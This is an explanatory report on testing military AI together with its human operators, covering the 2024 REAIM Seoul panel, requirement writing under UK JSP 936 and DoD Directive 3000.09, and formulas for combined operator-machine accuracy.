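# Standards and metrics for evaluating military AI systems that include their operators

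## Why testers propose counting the operator as part of the system

Armed forces test equipment before they accept it from a supplier and again before they send it into service. This work, called test and evaluation, involves collecting evidence on how a system performs and judging whether it is good enough for its purpose. When the equipment contains AI, such as software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, testers have mostly concentrated on the software. They run it on many examples, count the errors and report a score. But in service, a person usually reads the output and decides what to do, and that decision changes the result.

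In September 2024, a group of specialists proposed that militaries count the operator as part of the system under test. They made the proposal in Seoul at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of international meetings that the Netherlands and South Korea started. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman et al., 2024) records the positions of five contributors: David Helmer of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Michael Boardman of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Kate Conroy of Queensland University of Technology, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army, and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. The panel also included Zena Assaad and Yasmin Afina, according to a recap of the summit by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies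 (HCSS, 2024).

In the central proposal, Helmer argued that the definition of an autonomous or semi-autonomous "system" should include the algorithm, the platform that carries it and "the humans whose actions affect performance". He thought this applied to practically every military AI product, since nearly all of them involve a human who corrects the AI's mistakes or introduces new ones. A system defined this way can be called a human-inclusive system. Helmer added that the new definition needs supporting standards and requirements, along with metrics and a way to evaluate them.

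### From the algorithm's score to the result in use

Helmer starts from the problem that a buyer wants to know how a product will perform on operations but cannot predict this from the algorithm's score. In the drone example, the software can mark a vehicle correctly or incorrectly, and the analyst can accept or change the mark, which makes four cases. The mission goes well if the analyst accepts a correct mark or fixes a wrong one, and badly if the analyst accepts a wrong mark or rejects a correct one. Testing only the software shows which marks are correct, but not whether the analyst will accept or change them.

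Buyers tend to fill this gap by assuming that a human will fix the machine's errors. Many military capabilities depend on this, Helmer said, and testers generally do not check effectively whether it happens. They often ignore the opposite case, where a person overrules a machine that was right. Because operators can both correct errors and introduce them, the algorithm's score can understate or overstate how well the whole system performs. A product whose algorithm is 95% reliable may do worse in service than one at 90% whose operators handle its errors better.

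*A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) describes a simulation in which a ground vehicle crosses a mined road network while a drone scans the road ahead. A human or an AI classifies the footage as clear or not clear, and a human or an AI picks the road. The simulation held technical performance constant and varied only the division of labour. In one version the human had to approve the AI's classification, in another the human could veto the AI's choice of road, and in another the AI could overrule the human when the AI was more confident. These changes significantly altered the results, measured by travel time, path length, mines hit and classification errors. The mixed arrangements did not consistently perform between the human-only and AI-only versions, so a buyer could not test the human and the AI separately and assume that the combination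 would fall somewhere in between.

However, the humans in this simulation were a few lines of rules. The simulated approver, for instance, demands less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and 20% more after an encounter with a mine. The simulation therefore shows that the arrangement can matter a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence of how much it matters with real soldiers. Helmer told the Seoul audience that nobody can yet do validated modelling of this sort.

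Boardman reached the same conclusion as Helmer by considering accountability. If the human user answers for what an AI-based system does, he argued, testers have to include that user, along with the user's training, understanding of the system and ability to intervene when needed. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) shows what goes wrong when the user is left out, using the example of a car on a motorway that suddenly hands full control to the driver in a difficult situation. The driver has neither the time nor the information to act, and then takes the blame for a fault in the design. A military that tests only the machine could put its operators in that position without noticing. Boardman also wanted systems tested again whenever the context of use changes, quickly and in theatre if necessary, and wanted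 testers to find ways to explain their results to the people who use these systems and decide on their use.

Conroy tied the proposal to the *Blueprint for Action* that had just come out of the Seoul summit. The states that supported it, 61 according to HCSS, committed to discussing measures such as rigorous test and evaluation protocols. Conroy argued that testers have to run those protocols with human operators to learn whether people can use the systems responsibly. She said specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) already have methods for this, such as eye tracking and self-reports of fatigue or overload, but need to adapt them for AI systems that require monitoring after deployment.

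Hepworth was concerned with how militaries approve technology. Traditional assurance is often prescriptive and focuses on inputs, and he doubted that this suits technology as unpredictable as AI. He preferred to judge outcomes, meaning whether the system achieves the desired result within legal and ethical limits. Although he did not say so, this leads easily to Helmer's definition, because the operator and machine produce the outcome together. Harjani was the most cautious of the five and warned that the politics of who writes the standards, both between countries and within militaries, could draw attention away from their content.

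### What would change and what would stay

Helmer thought that the purpose of testing, even with AI, is still to define and reduce risk. Much of the difficulty with operators predates AI, since they regularly surprise designers by how they use new capabilities of any kind, or by not using them. In his view, only some testing methods need to change. Algorithm tests rely on very large numbers of trials, but a human participant can complete only a few, and testing with people has traditionally come late in development, when changes are hard to make.

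Counting the operator as part of the system could hide faults in the machine, because a good operator will compensate for them. This is a reason to keep testing the software on its own as well. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar proposal for civilian AI and treat the human as "an integral part of the system being evaluated". They keep standalone tests as a cheap first tier. A middle tier uses substitutes for real participants, such as AI models of human users, and the expensive tests with real people come when a system approaches deployment. This sequence is also their answer to the objection that human participants cost too much and slow everything down. Their motives are mostly about work and society, so they do not settle the military case. But they cite a directly relevant finding by Bansal and colleagues that developers who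 maximise an AI's accuracy on its own can make the human-AI pair less useful, because people struggle to predict how a highly complex model will behave.

Another reason to keep the machine-only tests is that nobody can judge whether an operator trusts the machine too much without knowing how well it performs. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that operators can only adjust their reliance on a system to a known level of performance.

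For the same review, Richard and colleagues collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. One, which goes untested, is that a human operator can serve as a control on the system, with an accurate picture of what it is doing and the awareness, authority and time to step in. They conclude that oversight "cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator". Approval rates are hard to interpret because operators approve more recommendations when the system gets better and also when approving becomes a habit. The researchers therefore advise recording when and why operators reject recommendations. The review concerns AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little instruction, and draws on public documents, so classified programmes may do better.

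### What the audience in Seoul accepted

The organisers asked the audience which statements describe human-centred testing of military AI. About 20% of them worked mainly in test and evaluation, and the rest came from fields such as law, diplomacy, arms control and defence policy.

More than half of the participants agreed, with little dissent, that the definition includes testing AI systems with human operators in the intended context before use, and evaluating how effective the systems are with those operators. They also agreed that it includes compliance with international humanitarian law. Support for letting human factors affect decisions on what to buy was weaker, though still positive. Participants split evenly on whether the definition should include designing for operators' wellbeing. More disagreed than agreed with the statement that "human performance is measured when using AI-enabled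 systems".

This last result is hard to reconcile with the first two, because testers could hardly evaluate a system's effectiveness with its operators without measuring what the operators do. Helmer and colleagues give no reasons for the vote and no head count, so the result supports only weak conclusions. Perhaps some participants took the statement to mean grading individual soldiers rather than measuring what a typical trained operator and a machine achieve together. The audience also asked not to spend time on definitions or mathematics, and the proposal needs some of both.

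Governments have since moved slightly in the same direction. The outcome document of the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, invites states to involve relevant personnel in development and testing and to write testing requirements into procurement (REAIM, 2026). It mentions training and fatigue as factors in deciding how closely humans should be involved, but contains no measure of human performance. It also has less backing than the Seoul text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, counted 40 endorsements, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Neither the United States nor China is among them.

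### The basic terms

A human-machine team consists of people and machines that pursue the same goal and coordinate their actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues add that they do so over a longer period, which gives the people time to learn how the machine behaves. The term is narrower than "human-inclusive system", which also covers a guard who reacts to an automatic alarm, though few would call the guard and the alarm a team. Testers came to human-machine teams late. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (2021), a presentation abstract from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, states that these systems "have never gone through" test and evaluation.

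Human systems integration is the US name for designing and managing equipment around the people who will use it. The British call it human factors integration. The discipline covers much more than testing, but it contains most of the knowledge about operators.

Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers are still designing a system. Militaries also test with people in operational testing, where typical users carry out realistic missions with the system and the results inform decisions on buying and fielding it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate a version representative of what will go into production or service, with trained operators and in realistic conditions. The department's companion volume for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), took effect on the same day.

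An operator can take part in a test without anyone measuring what the operator contributes. Redesign is also expensive by the time of a full operational test, so the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises examining human systems integration, human-machine teaming and calibrated trust (reliance that matches how well the system performs in the conditions at hand) during development.

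Three more words are easy to confuse, and Helmer's call depends on all of them.

- A **standard** is an agreed document that sets out requirements or methods and that a contract can cite.
- A **requirement** is a statement of what a particular system must do, under stated conditions.
- A **metric** is a defined quantity, with a method of measurement, that testers use to judge whether the system meets a requirement.

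For the drone software, a requirement might be that a trained analyst using it at night finds a certain share of the vehicles within a certain time. The share and the time become metrics once someone decides how to measure them. A standard could define that method for every buyer, so that results from different products are comparable. The buyer also has to set an acceptance criterion, the measured result at which it agrees the supplier has met the requirement.

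### Where testing falls in a purchase

Procurement differs from country to country, but Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identify six phases in a typical military purchase:

1. The military assesses its operational requirements, meaning what it needs to be able to do.
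2. It specifies technical requirements, which should be explicit and testable and fit to go into a contract.
3. It explores what suppliers can offer and invites tenders.
4. It evaluates the bids, negotiates and selects a supplier.
5. It manages the contract and the delivery.
6. It reviews the purchase.

Formal testing of the delivered product happens mainly in the fifth phase, when the buyer decides whether to accept it. A system that passes does not automatically enter service. Richard and colleagues explain that an authority outside the test organisation usually makes the decision to field it, weighing the testers' judgement against operational need, cost and schedule.

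Testers' work starts well before delivery, however. Under the US Department of Defense instruction, planning for operational tests starts alongside the acquisition strategy, so that it can inform measurable requirements and the contract. Some buyers can also compare AI models before they choose a supplier. In November 2025, the UK began piloting the AI Model Arena, where it uses defence benchmarks to evaluate four qualities of the model: performance, reliability, robustness and security.

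With AI, the six phases often overlap and repeat. The F-35 fighter took from the mid-1990s to 2011 to go from concept to first delivery, but companies that sell military AI told a British parliamentary committee that they measure product timelines in weeks or months. Developers retrain and update a model after the buyer has accepted it, so a single acceptance test covers only the version tested. Goussac and Boulanin also point out that traditional acceptance tests suit hardware that always responds the same way under the same conditions, and that machine learning strains this assumption. The assumption has never held for human operators.

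The phases matter for Helmer's proposal because the requirements from the second phase feed into the contract, which determines what the supplier has to deliver and prove. If those requirements cover only the algorithm, a supplier can meet all of them without showing that any soldier can use the product.

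## Writing requirements that cover both people and machine

A buyer writing a requirement for an operator and a machine together has to decide who counts as part of the system, who does which task, and what they have to achieve. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, sets rules on all three for ministry staff who develop, buy or use AI. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones, and some of its most useful clauses are only recommendations.

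### Who is inside the system

Helmer wanted to count every human whose actions affect performance. Taken literally, that includes the technician who cleaned the drone's camera and the instructor who trained the analyst. The UK Ministry of Defence has an even broader definition of "users", which covers operators, maintainers and support personnel, plus anyone who comes into contact with the system or feels its effects. Project teams must also identify everyone the system could affect, including the targets of military action.

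This is a sensible list for deciding whose needs and safety to consider, but it has too many people to recruit for a trial, and some of them, such as the target of a strike, play no part in operating the system. A more practical rule is to include a person if what they do between the input and the result could change whether the system passes. In the drone example, the rule always includes the analyst. It includes the commander if the requirement concerns decisions to strike, but not if the requirement concerns the accuracy of the analyst's reports. It includes a maintainer if the requirement covers a month of flying, because a badly adjusted camera would spoil the footage. For a two-hour trial, the buyer can instead state that the camera is in good order.

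The buyer therefore has to choose the result before drawing the boundary. The requirement should state how anyone left outside the boundary is assumed to behave. If the commander is assumed to answer within a minute, but real commanders take five, the test result no longer applies.

The boundary also affects which rules apply. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so software that finds vehicles for an unarmed surveillance drone appears to fall outside it, even if a strike follows. JSP 936 lists this kind of software as in scope. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, proposes treating the whole kill chain (the steps from finding a target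 to attacking it) as a weapon system. That would put the software, the analyst and the commander inside one boundary. The test would be more realistic, but it would be harder to find out who or what caused a failure. A buyer can address this by setting one requirement for the whole chain and another for each operator and machine within it.

### Who does what, and what happens when the machine fails

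Allocation of functions is the division of tasks and decisions between people and machines. JSP 936 requires project teams to analyse it "across all modes of function and levels of autonomy". The analysis must show that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. It must also establish what humans contribute to safety, performance and resilience, and to preventing bias.

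The teams have to cover every mode because one product can give its operator very different jobs. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, cites the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator who supervises and can step in. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. An operator who has to approve every attack will make different mistakes from one who watches and can interrupt, so a test in one mode is weak evidence about the other.

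The situation can also change after a human has made a decision. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. According to the article, the Pentagon's definitions leave unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A buyer can close this gap for a particular product by stating how long the human's decision remains valid and what the drones do when it expires.

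As a general fallback, Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to end an attack or get more input from the operator if it cannot complete the attack within the time and area the commander intended. When the radio link is down, the weapon can only end the attack, and a requirement should specify this. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would bar uncrewed platforms that lose communications from selecting and engaging targets that a human had not already selected.

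For the drone software, an allocation might look like this:

| Situation | What the software does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Marks vehicles and shows how confident it is | Accepts or changes each mark and sends a report |
| Too many vehicles to check | Puts the least certain marks first | Checks in that order and warns the commander that some marks remain unchecked |
| Weather outside the design limits | Displays a warning | Searches the whole picture and treats marks as hints |
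| Software stops | Displays a warning | Searches by eye |
| Video link drops | Shows the age of the last picture | Sends no new reports |

This table omits silent failure. The software may keep marking vehicles incorrectly without displaying a warning, so the analyst has no reason to switch to another way of working. The job of detecting these errors has to be assigned. It could go to an automatic check against images with known answers, or to the analyst, who would have to detect them within a set time.

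Falling back on human analysts also requires that they can still do the work unaided. JSP 936 calls for training on unusual cases that stress the team and force it back to older methods. A US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to assess how AI use affects the upkeep of essential military skills, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

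### Rewriting "95% accurate"

Suppose a buyer writes that "the classifier shall be 95% accurate", where the classifier is software that sorts vehicles in video footage into military and civilian. If 95 of every 100 vehicles in the footage are civilian, software that labels every vehicle civilian meets this requirement without finding any military ones. The requirement also doesn't specify the lighting, the altitude or the person who uses the output.

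A requirement on the analyst and the software together has to fix much more. All the figures in this version are illustrative.

| What the requirement fixes | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Result wanted | The analyst, using the software, shall report at least 90% of the military vehicles that come into view |
| Permitted errors | The analyst shall report no more than 2% of civilian vehicles as military |
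| Time available | Each report shall follow within 20 seconds of the vehicle's appearance |
| Operating conditions | Day and night, from 1,000 to 3,000 metres, over towns and open country, without snow; one military vehicle in five is camouflaged |
| Training and experience | Analysts have passed the standard imagery course, have six months to five years of experience, and have had two days of training on the product |
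| Crew size | One analyst per video feed, with no second checker |
| Workload | Up to 40 vehicles an hour plus routine radio messages, in the last two hours of an eight-hour shift |
| Machine failure | The analyst shall notice within 30 seconds that the software has stopped or become unreliable, and shall then find at least 75% of military vehicles by eye |
| Method of proof | 24 analysts from the units that will use the product work through footage the supplier has never seen; the results must meet the limits even after allowing for statistical error |

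The 90% target applies to finished reports by tired people with 20 seconds to act. The original 95% target measured something else, so the lower number does not make the new target easier. The two kinds of error have separate limits because they harm different people. A missed military vehicle endangers friendly troops, while a civilian vehicle reported as military could come under attack.

The supplier can choose how to reach these figures, whether with a better algorithm, a clearer display or better training. Without the two-day limit on training, however, a supplier could meet the requirement with a course longer than any army would run. If the requirement did not state the analysts' experience, the supplier could pass by using its own best people.

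A system's operational design domain is the stated set of operating conditions in which it is designed to work. JSP 936 warns that AI cannot be relied on outside these conditions and may still make errors within them. When the military buys a civilian robotic or autonomous product, the project team must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and test the AI for any drop in performance.

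Several other clauses in JSP 936 support a requirement of this kind. Project teams must identify the users and their characteristics, and write human factors requirements with acceptance criteria. They must involve users in testing, including after software updates and AI retraining. They should plan for the number of personnel and the skills they need. They should state how they will demonstrate that the system meets each requirement, with "meaningful measures of acceptable performance in the test and operational environment". This last clause comes closest to requiring a method of proof. It would be stronger as a "must", because a buyer can do little to hold a supplier to a requirement that nobody knows how to test.

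The buyer should still keep a separate figure for the software, and JSP 936 requires performance targets for AI components anyway.

### Where the pass mark comes from

People's current performance offers a starting point for setting a threshold such as 90%. Where AI supplements or replaces an existing approach, including human decision-making, JSP 936 requires teams to consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE), meaning that it performs at least as well overall as the existing approach.

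GALE suits systems that include people because evaluators can compare analysts using the software with the same analysts working without it. But many jobs done by people have never had a numerical target, so the buyer may first have to measure how well people do them now.

The word "globally" is also a problem because it seems to let an improvement in one respect make up for a loss in another. Suppose that analysts without the software find 85% of military vehicles and report 2% of civilian vehicles as military. With the software, they find 95% of military vehicles but misreport 4% of civilian ones. At 10 military and 30 civilian vehicles an hour, 100 hours of footage contain 1,000 military and 3,000 civilian vehicles. Analysts using the software therefore find 100 more military vehicles but also report 60 more civilian vehicles as military. GALE gives no weights for the two kinds of error,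 so it does not settle whether this is equivalent overall. The product fails in the example only because it exceeds the separate 2% limit. A buyer who relies on GALE should therefore also set a limit on any error that improvements elsewhere cannot excuse.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09, the best-known American rule on people and autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it sets no pass mark for that requirement. The phrase dates from the 2012 version, and the Pentagon kept it when it reissued the directive in January 2023. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again. The update was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in July, so a buyer needs to check which version is in force.

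Even people who write requirements have misread the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who headed capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said the policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise each engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that he was wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the reissued directive for not clearing up the ambiguity.

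The wording is deliberately vague. The US Mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's operating environment. Just Security adds that it also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and how the weapon might fail. This is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both a gun with seconds to stop a missile and a strike that officers plan for days. But two competent testers can reach opposite verdicts on the same weapon. One could pass it because an operator approved the list of targets that morning, while the other could fail it because nobody approved each shot.

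The U.S. Department of Defense recognizes the need for measures, but its Directive 3000.09 mostly assigns the work of writing them. For instance, the under secretary for research and engineering must oversee evaluation metrics for developmental tests and the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The directive's rules on the operator's display are easier to test. The display must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions are theirs and which are the system's. A tester can stop an exercise, ask operators what they and the system each do next, and count the wrong answers.

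The Senate committee's draft would make the phrase more concrete. Liang reports that it would require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, with fail-safes for manual control. Weapons would also have to give controllers enough monitoring data and record how they selected targets. Inspectors could check for most of these features, but confirming that a weapon has a stop button would not show that an operator can reach it in time.

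To set a pass mark, a buyer has to turn the phrase into specific decisions for a given weapon. For a gun that shoots down incoming drones, the requirement might be that the operator stops the gun before it fires in at least 99% of trials where a friendly aircraft enters the area. A test can show whether operators meet that requirement, but not whether 99% is an appropriate level of judgement. Whoever approves the weapon has to make that legal, moral and military choice openly.

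Changing the phrase would not avoid the problem. British policy uses "meaningful human control", which Just Security considers equally ambiguous. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, identifies three different policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners. A measured result would at least give all the partners the same evidence to debate.

### Does this turn people into components?

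Some people will dislike including soldiers in a specification alongside software. If the specification requires the operator to catch a certain share of the machine's errors, every missed error can look like the operator's fault. The operator could then be blamed for a faulty design, like the driver in van Diggelen and colleagues' example.

A requirement that covers both people and machine does not have to change who is legally responsible. JSP 936 keeps responsibility with humans as "unique moral agents" and adds that the operator is not solely responsible for the system's behaviour. Those in charge have to identify who is responsible for what throughout the system's life, such as who answers for the correctness of the training data. American policy also keeps responsibility with people. The June 2026 memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, according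 to the Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz. Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed.

Testers can help by reporting results for the machine, the person and the pair separately. Suppose the software alone finds 92% of military vehicles, analysts alone find 85%, and together they find 83%. Each does better alone, so the likely cause of the drop is the display or the way the buyer divided the work, and disciplining an analyst will not fix either. If 20 of 24 analysts accept the same wrong mark, the design is probably at fault too, but if only one does, that analyst may need more training.

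Separate results do not completely remove the risk that an analyst is blamed for an error. An investigator could still cite a finding that analysts catch 70% of errors as proof that a particular analyst should have caught a particular error. But the same test would let the analyst answer that when the ministry accepted the system, it knew analysts would miss the other 30%.

Another worry is that the human is only nominally in control. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). Naming an accountable commander does not address this if the commander has no time to think. A requirement with a time limit can help if testers plant wrong recommendations among the right ones. If trained operators cannot reject the wrong ones in time, the system fails the requirement. The buyer then has to slow the machine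 down, add people, or stop claiming that a human controls it.

This protection holds only at the workload tested. An analyst who can check 40 vehicles an hour may approve almost anything at 400, and commanders in a war will be tempted to raise the rate. The workload in the requirement should therefore also be the maximum allowed in use. JSP 936 already requires the ministry to re-examine how humans exert control when the context of use changes, and a tenfold rise in pace is surely such a change.

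## Calculating the combined performance of operator and machine

Simple arithmetic shows how a 95% reliable algorithm can produce a worse system than a 90% reliable one. Helmer and colleagues call capturing this trade-off an open problem. The difficulty lies in measuring how operators behave, since the calculation needs only three numbers. The machine's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its outputs that are correct. The correction rate, *r*, is the share of the machine's errors that the operator corrects. The wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the operator rejects or spoils.

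Of the four cases in the drone example, two give a correct final result. The operator leaves a correct output alone in a share *a*(1 − *w*) of all outputs, and fixes a wrong one in a share (1 − *a*)*r*. Combined performance, *S*, is the sum of the two:

*S* = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Here are two illustrative systems, each handling 2,000 vehicles.

| | 95% accurate machine | 90% accurate machine |
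|---|---|---|
| Correction rate, *r* | 20% | 70% |
| Wrongful override rate, *w* | 5% | 1% |
| Errors the operator corrects | 20 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Correct outputs the operator spoils | 95 of 1,900 | 18 of 1,800 |
| Correct final results | 1,825 (91.25%) | 1,922 (96.1%) |

The system with the better machine does almost five points worse. Its operator corrects 20 errors and introduces 95, so the machine would do better alone. These operators are hypothetical, but such losses occur with real people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people using a 90% accurate lie-detection model were right only 76% of the time.

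An operator can get more answers right with a less accurate machine if its errors are easier to spot. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, model an operator who sees the machine's confidence in each answer and follows the machine only when it is more likely to be right than the operator is. Suppose the operator alone is right 85% of the time and could use either of two machines. The first is 95% accurate, but if one of its right answers is paired at random with one of its wrong answers, the right one has the higher confidence score only 64% of the time. The second is 90% accurate, and its right answer has the higher score 96% of the time. The paper's formula gives a combined accuracy of 95.0% with the first machine and 96.2% with the second. These figures are optimistic because they assume the operator always knows when to defer.

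### When the operator improves the result

The operator helps when *S* is greater than *a*, which means that the errors corrected outnumber the errors introduced: (1 − *a*)*r* > *aw*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

*r*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is 9 at 90% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. The operator of the 95% machine has a ratio of only 4, far below the required 19, while the operator of the 90% machine has a ratio of 70, well above the required 9. But if that operator kept the same rates with a 99% accurate machine, the combined accuracy would be 98.7%, slightly worse than the machine alone.

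In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) derives the same condition for chains of AI models in which one model revises another's answer. Since the correction rate *r* cannot exceed 100%, no correction rate can make up for a wrongful override rate above 1 in 19 when the machine is 95% accurate. At 99% accuracy the limit is 1 in 99, so an operator who corrects every error still lowers overall accuracy if they also spoil 2% of the correct outputs.

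Operators also have fewer errors to catch when the machine is more accurate. An analyst who checks 40 vehicles an hour meets four errors an hour at 90% accuracy, but only one every two and a half hours at 99%. Human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, according to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), so the correction rate may fall just as the break-even ratio rises. Incentives may be an expensive solution. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes Bastani and Cachon's result that the accuracy-based pay needed to sustain people's effort rises in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. Armies do not usually pay analysts this way, but their analysts may be just as tempted to put in less effort.

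If *r* and *w* stay the same and add up to less than 100%, the formula always gives a higher *S* for a higher *a*, so an upgrade lowers the combined result only if operators behave differently with the new machine. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model how this could happen. In their model, workers divide limited effort among projects, and a more capable AI raises total output as long as the workers judge its ability correctly. If they overrate it, they cut their own effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI lowers output. This is a theoretical result about firms, but it gives a buyer good reason not to combine a new machine's accuracy with rates measured on the old one.

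### When some errors cost more than others

So far, every error has counted the same. In the GALE example, the software helped analysts find 100 more military vehicles, but they also misreported 60 more civilian ones. If misreporting a civilian vehicle is more than 1.67 times (100 divided by 60) as bad as missing a military one, the software made the overall result worse.

Whether the operator helps can also depend on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose a machine examines 1,000 military and 3,000 civilian vehicles, and an operator reviews every vehicle it marks as military. The operator correctly rejects the marks on 54 civilian vehicles but wrongly rejects the marks on 60 military ones.

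| | Machine alone | Machine and operator |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles missed | 50 | 110 |
| Civilian vehicles reported as military | 90 | 36 |
| Total errors | 140 | 146 |
| Total cost if a civilian error counts ten times as much | 950 | 470 |

The operator makes the system slightly less accurate but halves the cost of its errors. The break-even condition becomes:

*r*/*w* > [*a*/(1 − *a*)] × [average cost of an introduced error ÷ average cost of a corrected error]

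At 95% accuracy, the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9 if the errors that the operator corrects are ten times as serious as the ones the operator introduces. If the introduced errors are ten times as serious, it rises to 190. Whoever approves the requirement should set the relative weight of the two kinds of error before the trial, so that no one can later pick the weight that makes the product pass.

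Costs can also help decide which outputs an operator should check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for this. Let *q* be the probability that an output is correct, *e* the probability that it is wrong after a person has reviewed it, *c* the cost of the review and *L* the loss from an error. Review lowers the expected loss only if:

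*q* < 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*

If an error carries a loss of 100 units, a review carries a loss of 2, and reviewed outputs are still wrong 3% of the time, people should review only outputs whose chance of being correct, *q*, is below 95%. For a military analyst, the loss from a review is mostly time taken from other outputs. The rule needs a trustworthy estimate of *q* for each output, and it does not remove the need for checks that the law or a commander requires.

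### Time limits and extra operators

An operator with too little time checks only a share *t* of the outputs. If a gun fires unless the operator stops it, unchecked outputs take effect and *S* = *a* + *t*[(1 − *a*)*r* − *aw*]. If the gun waits for approval, unchecked outputs lapse and *S* = *t*[*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*]. With the 90% machine and its operator, checking half the outputs gives an *S* of 93.05% if the rest take effect and 48.05% if they lapse. Every lapse counts as a failure in the second figure, although holding fire may be a much less serious mistake than firing wrongly.

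Considering advice also takes time that the operator needs to solve the problem unaided. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013, dating from the late 1980s) gives an example. A decision aid is right 70% of the time, and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user rejects half of the advice, whether or not it is right, and then has so little time left that only 40% of the replacement answers are right. Together they are right 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone.

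In that example, the user rejects half of the aid's errors but then finds the right answer only 40% of the time, so *r* is 20%. The user also rejects half of the correct advice and gets 60% of those cases wrong, so *w* is 30%. If the user accepts 70% of the good advice and 30% of the bad, the result rises to 66%. A worse aid, right only 55% of the time, gives 68% if its user accepts 90% of the good advice and 10% of the bad. Lehner and colleagues thus described Helmer's trade-off decades before the Seoul summit.

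The same formula gives the result of adding a second operator who checks the first one's work, with *S* in place of *a*. The 90% machine and its operator reach 96.1%, so the second operator improves the result only if the ratio of *r* to *w* is above about 25. A second operator with the same rates as the first would raise the result to 97.9%. But the remaining errors are those the first operator missed, which are probably harder to spot. If the second operator catches only 20% of them, the result falls to 95.9%, slightly worse than with one operator.

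The second person could instead decide only the cases on which the first person and the AI, judging separately, disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement and finds that it beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets examined. If a 90% accurate machine and two 85% accurate analysts make independent errors on a yes-or-no question, the combined accuracy is 95.2%, and the second analyst reviews only 22% of cases. The arrangement does, however, require an analyst who has not seen the machine's answer.

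### Sensitivity and response bias

An operator can have a low correction rate because the machine's errors are hard to see or because the operator is reluctant to overrule it. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations by measuring sensitivity, which is how well the operator can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and response bias, which is how readily the operator rejects outputs rather than accepting them.

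In a task with two possible answers, such as "military" or "civilian", rejecting a wrong output also corrects it. The operator's hit rate is then *r* and the false-alarm rate is *w*. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formulas, which in this case become:

Sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*w*)

Response bias: ln *β* = ½[*z*(*w*)² − *z*(*r*)²]

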